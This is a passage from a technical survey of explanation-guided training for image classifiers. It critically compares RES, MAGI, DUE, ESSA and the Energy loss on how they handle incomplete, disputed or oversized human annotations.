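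cells in each direction, the same as the last feature maps of ResNet-50, the network in the experiments. The factor $u$ must then have 7 by 7 cells too, and the formula does not say when a partly labelled cell counts as labelled. If a single marked pixel is enough, a target can reach up to 31 pixels past the outline. If a cell needs to be mostly marked, the cell with the cut-off petal may have no target at all.

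Another weakness of RES-L is that training adjusts the filter and the network together to reduce the same loss, so it can lower the loss by moving the targets towards whatever map the network already produces. The filter has at least 4,096 weights, while the maps of 100 training images have 4,900 cells in total, many of them presumably unlabelled. Gao and colleagues also tried a five-layer filter, but it did worse on validation images, and they suspect that the training set was too small for it.

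A filter of this kind only spreads existing marks, so it cannot mark a missed flower that is far from any outline. *MAGI Multi Annotated Explanation Guided Learning* (Zhang, 2023) instead uses marks from several annotators.

### A bound with no term for annotation error

Gao and colleagues also give what they call a theoretical justification for the loss. Let $L$ be the expected total loss on new images, $f^*$ the function that minimises it and $\hat f$ the trained network. Their theorem says that, with high probability,

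$$0 \le L(\hat f) - L(f^*) \le (K_1+K_2)\frac{C_1\|\theta^*\|}{m^{r/2}} + \frac{2C_2}{\sqrt N} + 2\delta$$

$K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how steeply the classification and explanation losses can change, and $m$ grows with the size of the network. $N$ is the number of training images, and δ is the shortfall from imperfect training. $C_1$, $C_2$ and $r$ are constants, and $\|\theta^*\|$ measures the size of the parameters of $f^*$. The first term on the right follows from assuming that some network comes close to $f^*$, and the second from assuming that the loss on the training images is close to the expected loss.

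The theorem limits how much worse the trained network can be than $f^*$, the best function for this loss. But the loss includes the annotators' marks, so if annotators always miss small flowers, $f^*$ is the best function for marks without small flowers, and the bound is the same as for perfect marks. The bound applies equally to the L1 loss that RES was meant to improve on. It also doesn't compare training with and without guidance, and the explanation loss makes the bound's first term larger by adding $K_2$.

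The bound also becomes useless in the limit where the tanh approximation is exact, because $K_2$ grows with γ, the steepest slope of $\tanh(\gamma(s-a))$. The evidence for RES therefore has to come from its experiments.

### Two tasks with 100 training images

Gao and colleagues tested RES on two binary classification tasks. For the first, they trained networks to classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman, using images from COCO, a large collection of captioned images. They left out images whose captions mentioned both, images with more than two people and images where the person was barely recognisable. The second task was to tell natural scenes from urban ones in photographs from Places365. Natural scenes included mountains, ponds, waterfalls, fields and forests, and urban scenes included houses, bridges, towers and streets.

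Each task had 1,600 photographs with human marks, split randomly into 100 for training, 750 for validation and 750 for testing. All methods fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 for 50 epochs (passes through the training images) and used Grad-CAM to make the maps. The baseline had no explanation loss, GRADIA used its L1 loss and HAICS used cross-entropy. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that people marked, recall is the share of the marked area that the map highlights, and F1 combines the two.

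| Task | Method | Accuracy | IoU | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Baseline | 68.35 ± 1.00 | 13.68 | 52.68 | 56.34 | 47.77 |
| Gender | GRADIA | 70.01 ± 1.47 | 16.66 | 64.07 | 51.84 | 53.35 |
| Gender | HAICS | 69.29 ± 0.50 | 17.56 | 60.06 | 56.48 | 54.90 |
| Gender | RES-G | 71.33 ± 0.53 | 22.97 | 76.47 | 63.90 | 63.54 |
| Gender | RES-L | 70.39 ± 0.35 | 23.60 | 76.32 | 65.75 | 65.24 |
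| Scenes | Baseline | 93.42 ± 0.43 | 38.55 | 89.67 | 60.96 | 68.47 |
| Scenes | GRADIA | 95.03 ± 0.35 | 39.60 | 87.98 | 63.47 | 70.80 |
| Scenes | HAICS | 94.89 ± 0.20 | 41.29 | 88.47 | 66.23 | 72.95 |
| Scenes | RES-G | 95.91 ± 0.31 | 45.97 | 87.54 | 82.88 | 82.90 |
| Scenes | RES-L | 95.53 ± 0.54 | 44.64 | 86.37 | 88.01 | 84.78 |

RES-G had the highest accuracy on both tasks, about 3.0 points above the baseline on gender and 2.5 on scenes. Its lead over GRADIA is less certain. On gender, RES-G led by 1.3 points, or about ten of the 750 test photographs, but GRADIA's accuracy varied by more than that between runs. RES-L led GRADIA by only about three photographs. On scenes, RES-G led GRADIA by 0.9 points, with much less variation between runs.

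The maps improved more than the accuracy did. On the gender task, IoU rose from 13.68 to about 23, well above what the other two methods reached. Gao and colleagues say RES-L had the largest gains in IoU and F1 on both tasks, but RES-G had the higher IoU on the scene task.

Precision on scenes fell under every form of guidance, most of all under RES. Recall rose from 61% to 83% with RES-G and 88% with RES-L, so the maps covered much more of what people had marked but were slightly less selective. A loss that rewards saliency inside the marks and does not penalize it on unlabelled background could easily have this effect. RES does not always make maps less selective, though, since precision rose sharply on gender.

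The precision figures may not measure spreading over unlabelled background. If IoU and F1 compare the same two regions, then $\text{IoU} = \text{F1}/(2-\text{F1})$. This curve bends upwards, so the average IoU over many images can't be lower than the IoU that the formula gives for the average F1. For RES-G on gender, an average F1 of 63.54% implies an average IoU of at least 46.6%, about twice the reported 22.97%. Every row of the table has the same discrepancy, so the two scores must come from different regions or different images. Gao and colleagues mention that IoU covers only the positive marks, while precision, recall and F1 also use the negative marks. If those three scores leave out unlabelled pixels, as the loss does, only IoU would be affected by saliency that spreads there.

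GRADIA applies its loss to every unmarked pixel but still beat the baseline on both tasks. The harm from missed regions therefore did not cancel the benefit of guidance, at least with 100 images. This is less surprising for gender, where Zhang and colleagues expect the relevant regions to be mostly facial features, than for scenes, where they describe evidence spread over several parts of the picture. Gao and colleagues did not count the regions their annotators missed, or deliberately remove marks to see whether RES's advantage grew.

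The method also relied on more labelled data than the 100 training images, because the researchers chose the tolerance and the version of the learned filter by performance on the 750 validation photographs. Someone with only 100 labelled images would have had to set some aside for tuning or guess these settings.

### Which part of RES helps

RES differs from GRADIA in its tolerance, threshold, smoothing, selective penalty and use of negative marks. Removing these one at a time would show which of them matter, but Gao and colleagues did this only for the tolerance.

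RES-L beat the baseline in both accuracy and map quality on the gender photographs at all seven values of α tested, from 0 to 0.3. This includes 0, which removes the tolerance. Test accuracy was highest somewhere between 0.001 and 0.1. Most of the gain over the baseline therefore doesn't depend on the tolerance.

The tolerances Gao and colleagues settled on, 0.001 for gender and 0.01 for scenes, may allow almost no error. A labelled cell on the wrong side of the threshold has a mismatch of 2, because the map gives 1 and the mark −1 or the reverse. If the loss averages over a 7 by 7 grid, one wrong cell adds $2/49 \approx 0.041$, about four times the larger tolerance. If it averages over all 224 by 224 pixels, a tolerance of 0.01 would allow about 250 wrong pixels, or half a percent of the image. The paper does not specify which grid the loss averages over.

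RES-G and RES-L differ only in the filter, and neither is consistently better. No experiment removes the smoothing, and none tests the selective penalty by applying the rest of the loss to all pixels. Gao repeats the experiments in the dissertation with the same numbers and adds neither test.

The comparison with HAICS also doesn't show whether the selective penalty explains RES's advantage. Gao and colleagues gave HAICS both positive and negative marks. If their version skips unlabelled pixels, it already has a selective penalty, and RES must have beaten it for some other reason. If it treats unlabelled pixels as irrelevant, the selective penalty, the threshold or the smoothing could explain the difference.

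### Training with ten or twenty images

The harm from imperfect marks is clearest with smaller training sets. Gao and colleagues repeated the gender experiment with 10, 20, 50 and 100 images. With 10 and 20 images, GRADIA and HAICS were less accurate than the unguided baseline. RES was more accurate than the baseline at every size, by 2% to 5%, and its IoU was 60% to 80% higher in relative terms.

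They suggest that GRADIA and HAICS treat noisy marks as exact and overfit to them. This is plausible because, with only ten images, a few bad outlines make up a large share of the supervision. But the experiment doesn't separate annotation errors from other causes. Both older losses require saliency close to 1 over the whole mark, which may be too demanding for a network with ten examples even if every outline is perfect. RES replaces part of that requirement with a threshold that adapts to the network. Training the older methods on careful segmentation masks of the same ten people would have helped distinguish these explanations.

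GRADIA and HAICS overtook the baseline as the training set grew. This fits errors that vary from image to image, such as loose outlines, better than consistent omissions, which more images would not have corrected. More labelled images may therefore solve part of the problem without a special loss, as long as annotators don't all miss the same things.

### Ratings and examples

The test marks share the flaws of the training marks, so a higher IoU is weak evidence that RES overcomes those flaws. A rating study avoided this problem by having three people judge the maps directly. They rated maps from the test images of both tasks, with the five methods' maps for each image shown in random order. A score of 5 meant the map clearly showed the relevant details and nothing irrelevant, and a score of 1 meant it showed only irrelevant areas.

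| Method | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.79 | 1.25 |
| GRADIA | 3.92 | 1.24 |
| HAICS | 3.95 | 1.23 |
| RES-G | 4.40 | 0.91 |
| RES-L | 4.35 | 0.89 |

Both versions of RES did significantly better than the other three methods, and the two older methods, GRADIA and HAICS, did only slightly better than the baseline. The differences between GRADIA and HAICS, and between RES-G and RES-L, were not significant. The *p*-values are extremely small, down to about $10^{-37}$ for RES-G against the baseline, because the study had many ratings. But the ratings came from only three people, who rated the same images repeatedly, and the test treats each rating as independent. The study is good evidence that these raters preferred RES maps, but weaker evidence of how other people would judge them.

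It also measures only plausibility. In one photograph of a person with a dog, the baseline, GRADIA and HAICS all highlight the space between the two, while both versions of RES highlight the person, mainly the face. This looks like a real improvement, since the space between them has no obvious connection to gender.

The examples from natural scenes are harder to judge. In one, the other methods highlighted the surface of the water and RES highlighted a wild animal. In another, RES moved the saliency from a field of grass to the wildflowers. Gao and colleagues argue that a network that relies on the most distinctive features should also work better on new images, even where all the networks already predict the right label. But their nature class includes ponds and waterfalls, so water is good evidence for the label, as is grass in a field. If the network did stop using them, it would have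 less evidence for the label in a photograph with no animals or flowers.

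## Filling in missing marks: several annotators and partly labelled scans

RES leaves unlabelled pixels out of the loss, but other methods estimate the missing labels from other people's marks on the same image or from marks on nearby slices of the same scan. Statisticians call this imputation, and how well it works depends on why the labels are missing. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) gives the standard distinction between values missing at random and values whose absence depends on something unobserved. Gaps are random when an annotator runs out of time halfway through a shuffled pile of images, but not when an annotator overlooks faint lesions, because the marked lesions then look different from the unmarked ones.

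### Pooling marks by simple rules

When several people have marked an image, the simplest estimates need no model. The union keeps every pixel that anyone marked, the intersection keeps only those that everyone marked, and a majority vote keeps those that more than half marked. Suppose each of three annotators has a 20% chance of missing a flower and a 5% chance of wrongly marking a patch of ground, independently of the others. The middle column shows the result if all three instead miss the same fifth of the flowers, such as the small ones.

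| Rule | Flowers missed, independent errors | Flowers missed, shared errors | Ground wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Union | 0.8% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Majority vote | 10.4% | 20% | 0.7% |
| Intersection | 48.8% | 20% | 0.01% |

If the loss penalises everything outside the mask, leaving out a flower usually does more harm than including some extra ground, which favours taking the union of the annotations. Two chest X-ray methods from 2026 do this. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* merges all the boxes on an image, and *Learning from the Right Regions* merges those that belong to the same diagnosis.

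Medical researchers often use STAPLE, an algorithm that estimates each annotator's reliability and weights their marks accordingly. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) tested it on simulated masks from 3 to 30 raters. With seven or more raters, STAPLE gave almost the same result as keeping every pixel that at least about a third of them had marked, a rule between majority vote and union. Estimating reliability may not help in practice either. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), which covers Indian traffic images, found that models did better when trained on majority-vote labels than on STAPLE labels, although these labels were vehicle types, not outlines.

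Researchers can also pool marks by averaging the loss over annotators. As with random omissions, the L1 loss then pushes each pixel's saliency toward the majority label, while the outside penalty lowers saliency at any pixel that even one annotator left unmarked. If exactly half the annotators marked a pixel, the L1 loss doesn't push its saliency in either direction.

### How MAGI generates a missing mark

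*MAGI* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) replaces these rules with a model of the annotators, designed for medical images where annotators disagree, some have left no mark, and nobody recorded who drew which outline. The observed variables are the image and whatever marks exist. There are three sets of hidden variables: $z^I$ describes the image, $z^T$ describes the true region, and $c^u$ describes the habits of annotator $u$, such as drawing wide or tight outlines. Since nobody knows the true region, the model uses a consensus mask of the existing marks in its place.

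Training repeats these steps:

1. Two encoder networks compute $z^I$ from the image and $z^T$ from the consensus mask.
2. A decoder combines them with each $c^u$ and draws $\hat E_u$, an estimate of the mask that annotator $u$ would have drawn. It does this even for annotators who left no mark.
3. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing two sets at the lowest total cost, matches each real mark to a different generated one. The cost is their L1 distance.
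4. Training adjusts the encoders, the decoder and the $c^u$ to reduce the distance within each pair.
5. The explanation loss compares the classifier's Grad-CAM map $s$ with all the generated masks:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = \sum_u w_u\,\|\hat E_u - s\|_1, \qquad \sum_u w_u = 1$$

The real marks therefore reach the classifier only through the generator.

Zhang and colleagues derive the generator from variational inference, a method for approximating the distribution of hidden variables. Their derivation includes penalties that keep the hidden variables close to a standard normal distribution, but the final training objective leaves these out. Without these penalties, the encoders can shrink their random part to zero and produce a single best guess, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

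Training also learns the weights $w_u$, which are meant to favour careful annotators. But the loss is linear in these weights, so if they can't be negative, it is lowest when all the weight goes to the annotator whose generated masks are closest to the classifier's current maps. For example, if the average distances for four annotators are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40, equal weights give a loss of 0.29, while giving the first annotator all the weight lowers it to 0.20. An annotator who marks the same shortcut that the network uses could therefore get the most weight.

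MAGI can restore a flower that one annotator missed if the others marked it, because the flower is then in the consensus mask. If every annotator missed it, the flower is absent from both the consensus mask and the real marks that the generator learns to reproduce. The image encoder could in principle recognise the flower from its resemblance to marked ones in other photographs, but marking it would raise the generator's loss on that image, so training favours leaving it unmarked.

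### Tests on nodules and tumours

Zhang and colleagues tested MAGI on two tasks. The first was recognising lung nodules in images from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of chest CT scans with outlines by up to four radiologists, using 100 training images and 2,400 test images. The second was recognising pancreatic tumours, using 40 training images and, by their description of the split, 281 test images. They added noise to the outlines by moving parts of them inward or outward. All methods used a ResNet-18 classifier. In the table, AUC is the chance that the network scores a random positive image higher than a random negative one.

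| Method | Pancreas accuracy | Pancreas AUC | Nodule accuracy | Nodule AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 85.1% | 96.1% | 66.4% | 71.8% |
| One mask chosen at random | 86.4% | 96.9% | 66.8% | 72.2% |
| Loss averaged over masks | 88.9% | 96.4% | 67.1% | 72.4% |
| 50% consensus | 88.8% | 95.6% | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| RES-G | 89.9% | 96.7% | 68.6% | 74.7% |
| MAGI | 90.0% | 96.9% | 69.0% | 74.2% |

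The averaged loss and the consensus mask performed almost identically, as expected if averaging the L1 loss amounts to a vote. MAGI was 1.3 points more accurate than consensus on the pancreas task, or about four images, and 1.6 points more accurate on nodules, or about 37 images. It beat RES-G by less than one image on the pancreas task and by about ten on nodules, where RES-G had the higher AUC. Zhang and colleagues do not report variation between runs and did not test the union or the intersection.

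The pancreas accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because the reported precision and recall imply that about 86% of the test images showed a tumour. Answering "tumour" every time would have been more accurate than the unguided network. At least one row of the original table may be a copying error, because HAICS and the random-mask method have the same five pancreas scores to three decimal places.

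The consensus of the generated masks had a mean squared error 32% lower than the consensus of the noisy masks on the pancreas images and 25% lower on the nodules. This is good evidence that MAGI can repair random boundary errors. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the generator would restore a lesion removed from every mask.

Better guidance may matter more when test images differ from the training images. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) trains a classifier with a guide map. A higher-quality guide raised the classifier's accuracy from 39.0% to 45.4% on one unfamiliar set of photographs and from 46.6% to 56.8% on another. MAGI's test images, by contrast, came from the same collections as its training images.

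The missing outlines in LIDC-IDRI may be deliberate. *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation on Sub-Centimetre Pulmonary Nodules* explains that four radiologists first read each scan separately, then reviewed their own marks alongside the other three's anonymised marks. They outlined only nodules that they judged to be at least 3 mm across. Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist put in that category, all four agreed on only 928. A radiologist who saw a colleague's mark and still drew no outline had probably decided that the lesion was too small or wasn't a nodule. MAGI overrides that judgement when it generates the missing outline.

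The consensus rule can hide the same disagreement. *Codebook-guided multi-cue normality modeling for pulmonary CT anomaly detection* gives a formula for 50% consensus on this collection that divides by the number of radiologists who outlined the nodule, not the number who read the scan. A nodule outlined by only one of the four would therefore have complete consensus. That study avoided this by keeping only nodules with at least three outlines. Zhang and colleagues kept 2,625 nodules, which suggests that they included most of those with a single outline. In that case, their consensus works like a union when selecting nodules and like a majority vote when drawing their edges.

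### Filling in the slices of a scan

A CT scan is a stack of slices, and annotators often outline a lesion on only a few of them. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *DUE*, fill in the slices between with a diffusion model, trained here to produce outlines. Let $A_i$ and $A_{i+1}$ be two marked slices and $A_j$ a marked slice between them. Training adds random noise ε to $A_j$, and the network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict that noise by minimising the average of

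$$\Big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\big(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,A_j + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon \;\big|\; m_pA_i,\ m_fA_{i+1},\ t\big)\Big\|^2$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ sets how much of the slice remains at noise step $t$, and $m_p$ and $m_f$ randomly blank out the neighbouring slices half the time. To fill a gap, the model generates some of the missing slices, then uses them to help generate the next ones.

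The model has to be trained on scans where the slices in between are also marked. Its inputs are marks and noise, not the scan itself. It can estimate how a tumour narrows between two outlines, but it has no information about a second tumour that lies entirely between the marked slices.

Each run starts from different noise, so the results vary. Zhao and colleagues repeat the process and measure uncertainty by the variance at each voxel, the 3D equivalent of a pixel. Repeated runs are slow, so they train another network to predict the variance directly. They convert a variance $u$ into a weight with $1/(1+e^u)$ and rescale the weights to run from 0 to 1. The table gives an example with 20 runs.

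| Runs that mark the voxel | Variance | Weight before rescaling | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 18 | 0.09 | 0.478 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.438 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |

A voxel that every run leaves blank gets full weight, because variance only measures whether the runs agree. This would probably happen to the hidden second tumour. Rescaling also discards the overall level of uncertainty, so the least certain voxel gets a weight of 0 even if its variance is tiny.

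Unexpectedly, the weight in DUE's loss formula multiplies the generated mark, not the penalty. Suppose a voxel has a generated mark of 1, a weight of 0.2 and a saliency of 0.8. The target becomes 0.2, so an L1 loss is 0.6 and training pushes the saliency down. If the weight multiplied the penalty instead, the loss would be 0.04 and training would push the saliency gently up. So if the code follows the formula, uncertainty about a mark makes the model treat the voxel as less relevant. RES's selective penalty would not penalise an uncertain voxel.

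Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of a 3D ResNet-18: one with no guidance, one that used the provided marks directly, and one that used DUE. For the pancreas task, they trained on 20 scans. PR-AUC, which averages precision over all levels of recall, is the more informative score for nodules because only about one test scan in 27 contained a nodule. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

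| Task | Guidance | AUC | PR-AUC | Map IoU | Map recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | None | 96.8 ± 4.2 | 99.1 ± 1.1 | 38.8 ± 16.9 | 49.1 ± 21.6 |
| Pancreas | Provided marks | 96.5 ± 5.4 | 99.2 ± 1.3 | 36.9 ± 5.4 | 42.4 ± 6.8 |
| Pancreas | DUE | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 51.2 ± 2.4 | 63.4 ± 4.2 |
| Nodules | None | 97.6 ± 0.4 | 81.7 ± 1.9 | 14.3 ± 6.6 | 30.1 ± 13.8 |
| Nodules | Provided marks | 96.6 ± 1.8 | 79.8 ± 4.4 | 31.5 ± 0.4 | 43.8 ± 5.1 |
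| Nodules | DUE | 98.6 ± 0.4 | 87.8 ± 1.3 | 33.3 ± 2.7 | 65.0 ± 4.4 |

Using the marks directly did not improve classification on either task, but DUE did. The clearest gain was on nodules, where DUE raised PR-AUC by 6 points over no guidance and 8 over direct guidance. But direct guidance accounted for most of the rise in IoU for the nodule maps, and DUE added less than 2 points. DUE's maps covered more of the marked area, but their precision fell from 97.7% to 90.2%.

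Zhao and colleagues also report much higher scores than GRADIA, HAICS and RES. Those methods used 2D networks that were given only the middle slice of each scan, so most of the gap comes from the missing slices.

The results don't show which part of DUE helps. Zhao and colleagues did not test using the generated slices without the uncertainty weights, replacing the diffusion model with linear interpolation, or leaving unmarked slices out of the loss. They also don't specify whether direct guidance treated unmarked slices as blank. If it did, part of DUE's gain could come from removing false zeros, which skipping those slices would also do.

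### New images for existing marks

Another way to get more from a small set of marks is to generate new images to go with them. *Explanation Iterative Supervision via Saliency-guided Data Augmentation* (Gu, 2023) calls this method ESSA. One network draws the area inside a mask, another draws the background, and a final layer joins them. Training alternates between this generator and a classifier guided with the RES loss.

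With 20 real training images of the pancreas, ESSA raised accuracy from 89.1% to 96.2%, compared with 92.7% for ordinary changes such as rotation and cropping. On nodules, with 100 training images, AUC rose from 78.7% to 87.9%. Accuracy rose only from 94.4% to 95.4%, but it is a poor measure here because always answering "no nodule" would score about 96%. On the pancreas task, the advantage in accuracy and AUC largely disappeared with larger training sets.

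ESSA gives the classifier more varied images, but every generated image keeps the errors of its mask. If an annotator missed a flower, the background network learns from a photograph with a flower outside the mask. It may then generate unmarked flowers in many new images.

### Errors that annotators share

The most direct comparison between filling in missing labels and skipping them used class labels. *SimLabel* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) trained a separate model for each of ten people who had labelled emotions in video clips, with 79% of the labels missing. When a person had not labelled a clip, their model learned from the other models' predictions, with more weight on people who usually agreed with them. For one type of model, this raised average accuracy from 0.81 to 0.84, and adding only confident predictions to the dataset raised it to 0.86. With another 40% of the labels removed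 at random, accuracy was 0.61 with skipping and 0.69 with the full method.

Randomly removed labels are the easiest to impute. Accuracy here is also measured against each person's own labels, so correctly predicting a person's mistake counts as a success. *QuMATL* (2025), which models annotators in a similar way, criticises MAGI and other earlier methods for ignoring correlations between annotators. This is only partly fair to MAGI, which uses one encoder and decoder for all annotators and varies only $c^u$ between them. Modelling the correlations more closely would help predict what an absent annotator would have drawn, but it would reproduce omissions that annotators share just as accurately.

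Some methods try to recover the true region rather than each person's marks. *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images* (Zhang, Tanno and colleagues, 2020) trains one network to estimate the true region and another to estimate each annotator's errors. The method assumes that annotators make errors independently, and its theory requires them to be right more often than wrong on average. If most annotators miss small lesions, the method may treat correct marks from the few who find them as errors.

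High agreement between annotators doesn't rule this out. For *BMD-45* (2026), a set of traffic-camera images, three to nine people labelled each image and agreed strongly on vehicle types (kappa 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet their consensus had a false-negative rate of 15.7% when compared with expert labels. The annotators had all started from the same pre-drawn boxes, so they may all have missed the objects that those boxes left out.

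Annotators can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some annotators had labelled hateful and others merely offensive. Annotators also highlighted the words behind their choice, and the highlights overlapped about as much between annotators who chose different labels (0.59) as between those who chose the same one (0.57). Those who disagreed had apparently noticed the same words but judged them differently. Radiologists who disagree about whether a spot is a nodule may also be judging the same evidence differently, in which case a consensus mask would record only one of two reasonable readings.

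## Bounding boxes that are too large: tests on everyday photographs

Unlike incomplete marks, which leave evidence out, bounding boxes usually include too much. The box around a sitting cat includes some of the sofa, and a hurried annotator may include a lot more. In 2023, Rao and colleagues tested how well different explanation losses work with such boxes. Their study is probably still the broadest comparison of these losses on ordinary photographs. It also introduced the Energy loss, which doesn't require the map to fill the box.

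### Rewarding the share of saliency inside the box

The L1 loss is lower when the saliency map fills the box evenly, so the network can reduce the loss by treating the sofa in the cat's box as evidence for "cat".

The Energy loss depends only on how much of the saliency falls inside the box. With $s_{ij}$ for the positive part of the saliency and $M_{ij}$ for the mask, the energy score and the loss are

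$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,s_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} s_{ij}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{exp}} = -E$$

Researchers had already used this score, under the name "energy-based pointing game", to evaluate explanation methods. It needs no threshold, so, unlike IoU, it is differentiable and can serve as a loss.

Suppose an image is a row of six cells, with a dog in cells 3 and 4. The exact box covers those two cells, and an enlarged box covers cells 2 to 5. The L1 figures are totals over the six cells.

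| Saliency in cells 1 to 6 | Energy score, exact box | Energy score, enlarged box | L1 loss, exact box | L1 loss, enlarged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 1.0, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 (the dog) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 (the enlarged box) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 (half the dog) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With the enlarged box, the L1 loss is lowest for a map that gives the background on either side of the dog as much saliency as the dog. The energy score is 1 both for that map and for one that covers only the dog, so which one the model learns depends on the classification loss. A drawback, shown in the last row, is that a map of half the dog also gets a perfect score, so the Energy loss doesn't encourage the model to use all the evidence in the box.

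The derivative shows how training changes a map that is not yet perfect. If $T$ is the total saliency, then

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial s_{ij}} = \frac{M_{ij}-E}{T}$$

For the first map in the table and the exact box, this is 0.10 in the dog's two cells and −0.31 in the other four. With the enlarged box, the upward push falls to 0.07 and is the same for the dog and the background in cells 2 and 5. The push disappears once no saliency remains outside the box. The Energy loss can therefore also teach the model to highlight some background, but it never requires the map to include any.

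Rao and colleagues compared the Energy loss with L1, the outside penalty, and their inside-only version of the HAICS cross-entropy. The cross-entropy version had little visible effect on the maps.

### Comparing hundreds of models

Rao and colleagues used two collections of everyday photographs. PASCAL VOC 2007 has 20 kinds of objects and about 2,500 training images, and COCO 2014 has 80 kinds and about 74,000 training images. A photograph can have several labels, each with its own map and mask. The mask for "bicycle" combines the boxes around all the bicycles, so a person standing outside those boxes counts as background. To save time, the researchers supervised the map for only one of each image's labels, chosen at random, at each training step.

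They fine-tuned three kinds of ResNet-50, each with a suitable way of computing maps:

- For an ordinary ResNet-50, they multiplied each input value by its gradient.
- For an X-DNN, a network without the usual constant terms, they used integrated gradients. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, which normally takes many backward passes but takes only one in an X-DNN.
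- For a B-cos network, they used the explanation built into its design, which splits the class score into contributions from individual pixels.

They also tried Grad-CAM, which gave similar results at the final layer. They applied the losses to maps at the input, the final layer and three layers in between, with three values of λ for each loss. Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024), who repeated part of the work in *"Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations" - A Reproducibility Study*, count 480 guided models in all.

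For each setting, Rao and colleagues kept the Pareto front, which consists of every saved model that no other model in that setting matched or beat on all three of F1, energy score and IoU. F1 measures how well the model predicts the labels. Picking a single winner would have been arbitrary, because one model can have better maps but worse predictions than another. If one loss's front lies beyond another's, it offers a better trade-off at every point. However, the fronts depend on the values of λ, and three values per loss is a small sample.

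The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and energy score on both datasets and with all three networks. The L1 loss gave the best trade-off between F1 and IoU, with few exceptions. Each loss therefore did best on the score that most resembles it.

Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, found the same pattern with boxes around birds. An energy-type loss raised the energy score from 78.8% to 86.6%, while a cross-entropy loss that rewards filling the box raised it to 83.7%. The cross-entropy loss did better on overlap between the highlighted area and the box, raising it from 58.4% without guidance to 76.9%, compared with 65.1% for the energy-type loss. The cross-entropy loss also lowered accuracy by about a point, while the energy-type loss hardly changed it.

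A fairer comparison uses a score that neither loss optimises. On the VOC test images that have segmentation masks, Rao and colleagues measured how much of the saliency inside each box fell on the object itself. Models trained with the Energy loss scored higher than those trained with L1 for every network, at both the input and the final layer. This is the best evidence that the Energy loss reduces reliance on background inside the box, at least as far as the maps show.

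However, the measure excludes saliency outside the box, so Sauter and colleagues calculated the share of all positive saliency that falls on the object. This equals the energy score multiplied by the share of in-box saliency on the object. They tested their best guided B-cos network on 100 COCO images with a single kind of object. On average, 35% of the saliency was inside the box and 33% of the in-box saliency was on the object, but only 16% of all saliency was on the object. Most of the saliency in guided maps can still fall on the background when the objects are small.

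### What the energy score depends on

A map that is equally bright everywhere has an energy score equal to the share of the image that the box covers. A score of 60% is therefore no better than chance if the box covers 60% of the image, but very good if the box covers 5%. Sauter and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between box size and energy score on COCO. Dividing the score by the square root of the box's area lowered the correlation to 0.17.

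They also trained a network with this correction in the loss, which gave a higher F1 but a lower energy score than the original Energy loss. The corrected loss was much weaker, because they used the same λ for both versions and the correction divides the score by 100 for a box of 100 by 100 pixels. A smaller λ in the original loss might have had the same effect, so the difference may have little to do with box size.

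The energy score also depends on how the researcher computes the map. *CBM-Bench* (2026) used this score to rank six networks that first predict named concepts, such as parts of a bird, and then predict the label from those concepts. On bird photographs, the rankings from two Grad-CAM-type methods correlated at 0.54, but neither correlated with the ranking from input times gradient (−0.03 in both cases). These correlations are imprecise because there were only six networks, but a network that scores higher than another under one method may not do so under a different method.

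### Enlarging the boxes on purpose

Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% or 50% to imitate careless drawing, and left the test boxes unchanged. If each side of the box grows by that amount, an object that exactly filled its original box takes up 83%, 64% or 44% of the new one. At 50%, more than half of the area that the L1 loss trains the map to highlight is then background.

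With the Energy loss, the results hardly changed, even with boxes enlarged by 50%. With L1, both energy score and IoU got steadily worse as the boxes grew. The same pattern held for the B-cos network guided at the input and for the other two networks guided at the final layer. Sauter and colleagues confirmed it on COCO with single training runs. The Energy loss still improved localisation at 50% enlargement, while L1-trained models began to fall below the unguided model in both F1 and energy score at 25%.

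The results match the calculation for the six cells. The Energy loss allows saliency in the extra strip of background, but the networks apparently gained little by putting it there, since the object was usually better evidence for the label. This may not be true when the strip contains a shortcut. Even the tightest box around a bicycle includes part of its rider, but it excludes a person standing next to the bicycle. An enlarged box may include that person too, and the Energy loss then no longer discourages the model from using them as evidence for the label.

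Badly misplaced boxes can also help a little. In a variant that supervises an internal layer of the network instead of the saliency map, Liang and colleagues gave each bird photograph the box from a different photograph. The overlap score still improved by about a quarter as much as with the correct boxes. Perhaps the network learned little about birds except that they tend to be near the middle of the picture, which would improve any score based on boxes.

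### Objects without a box

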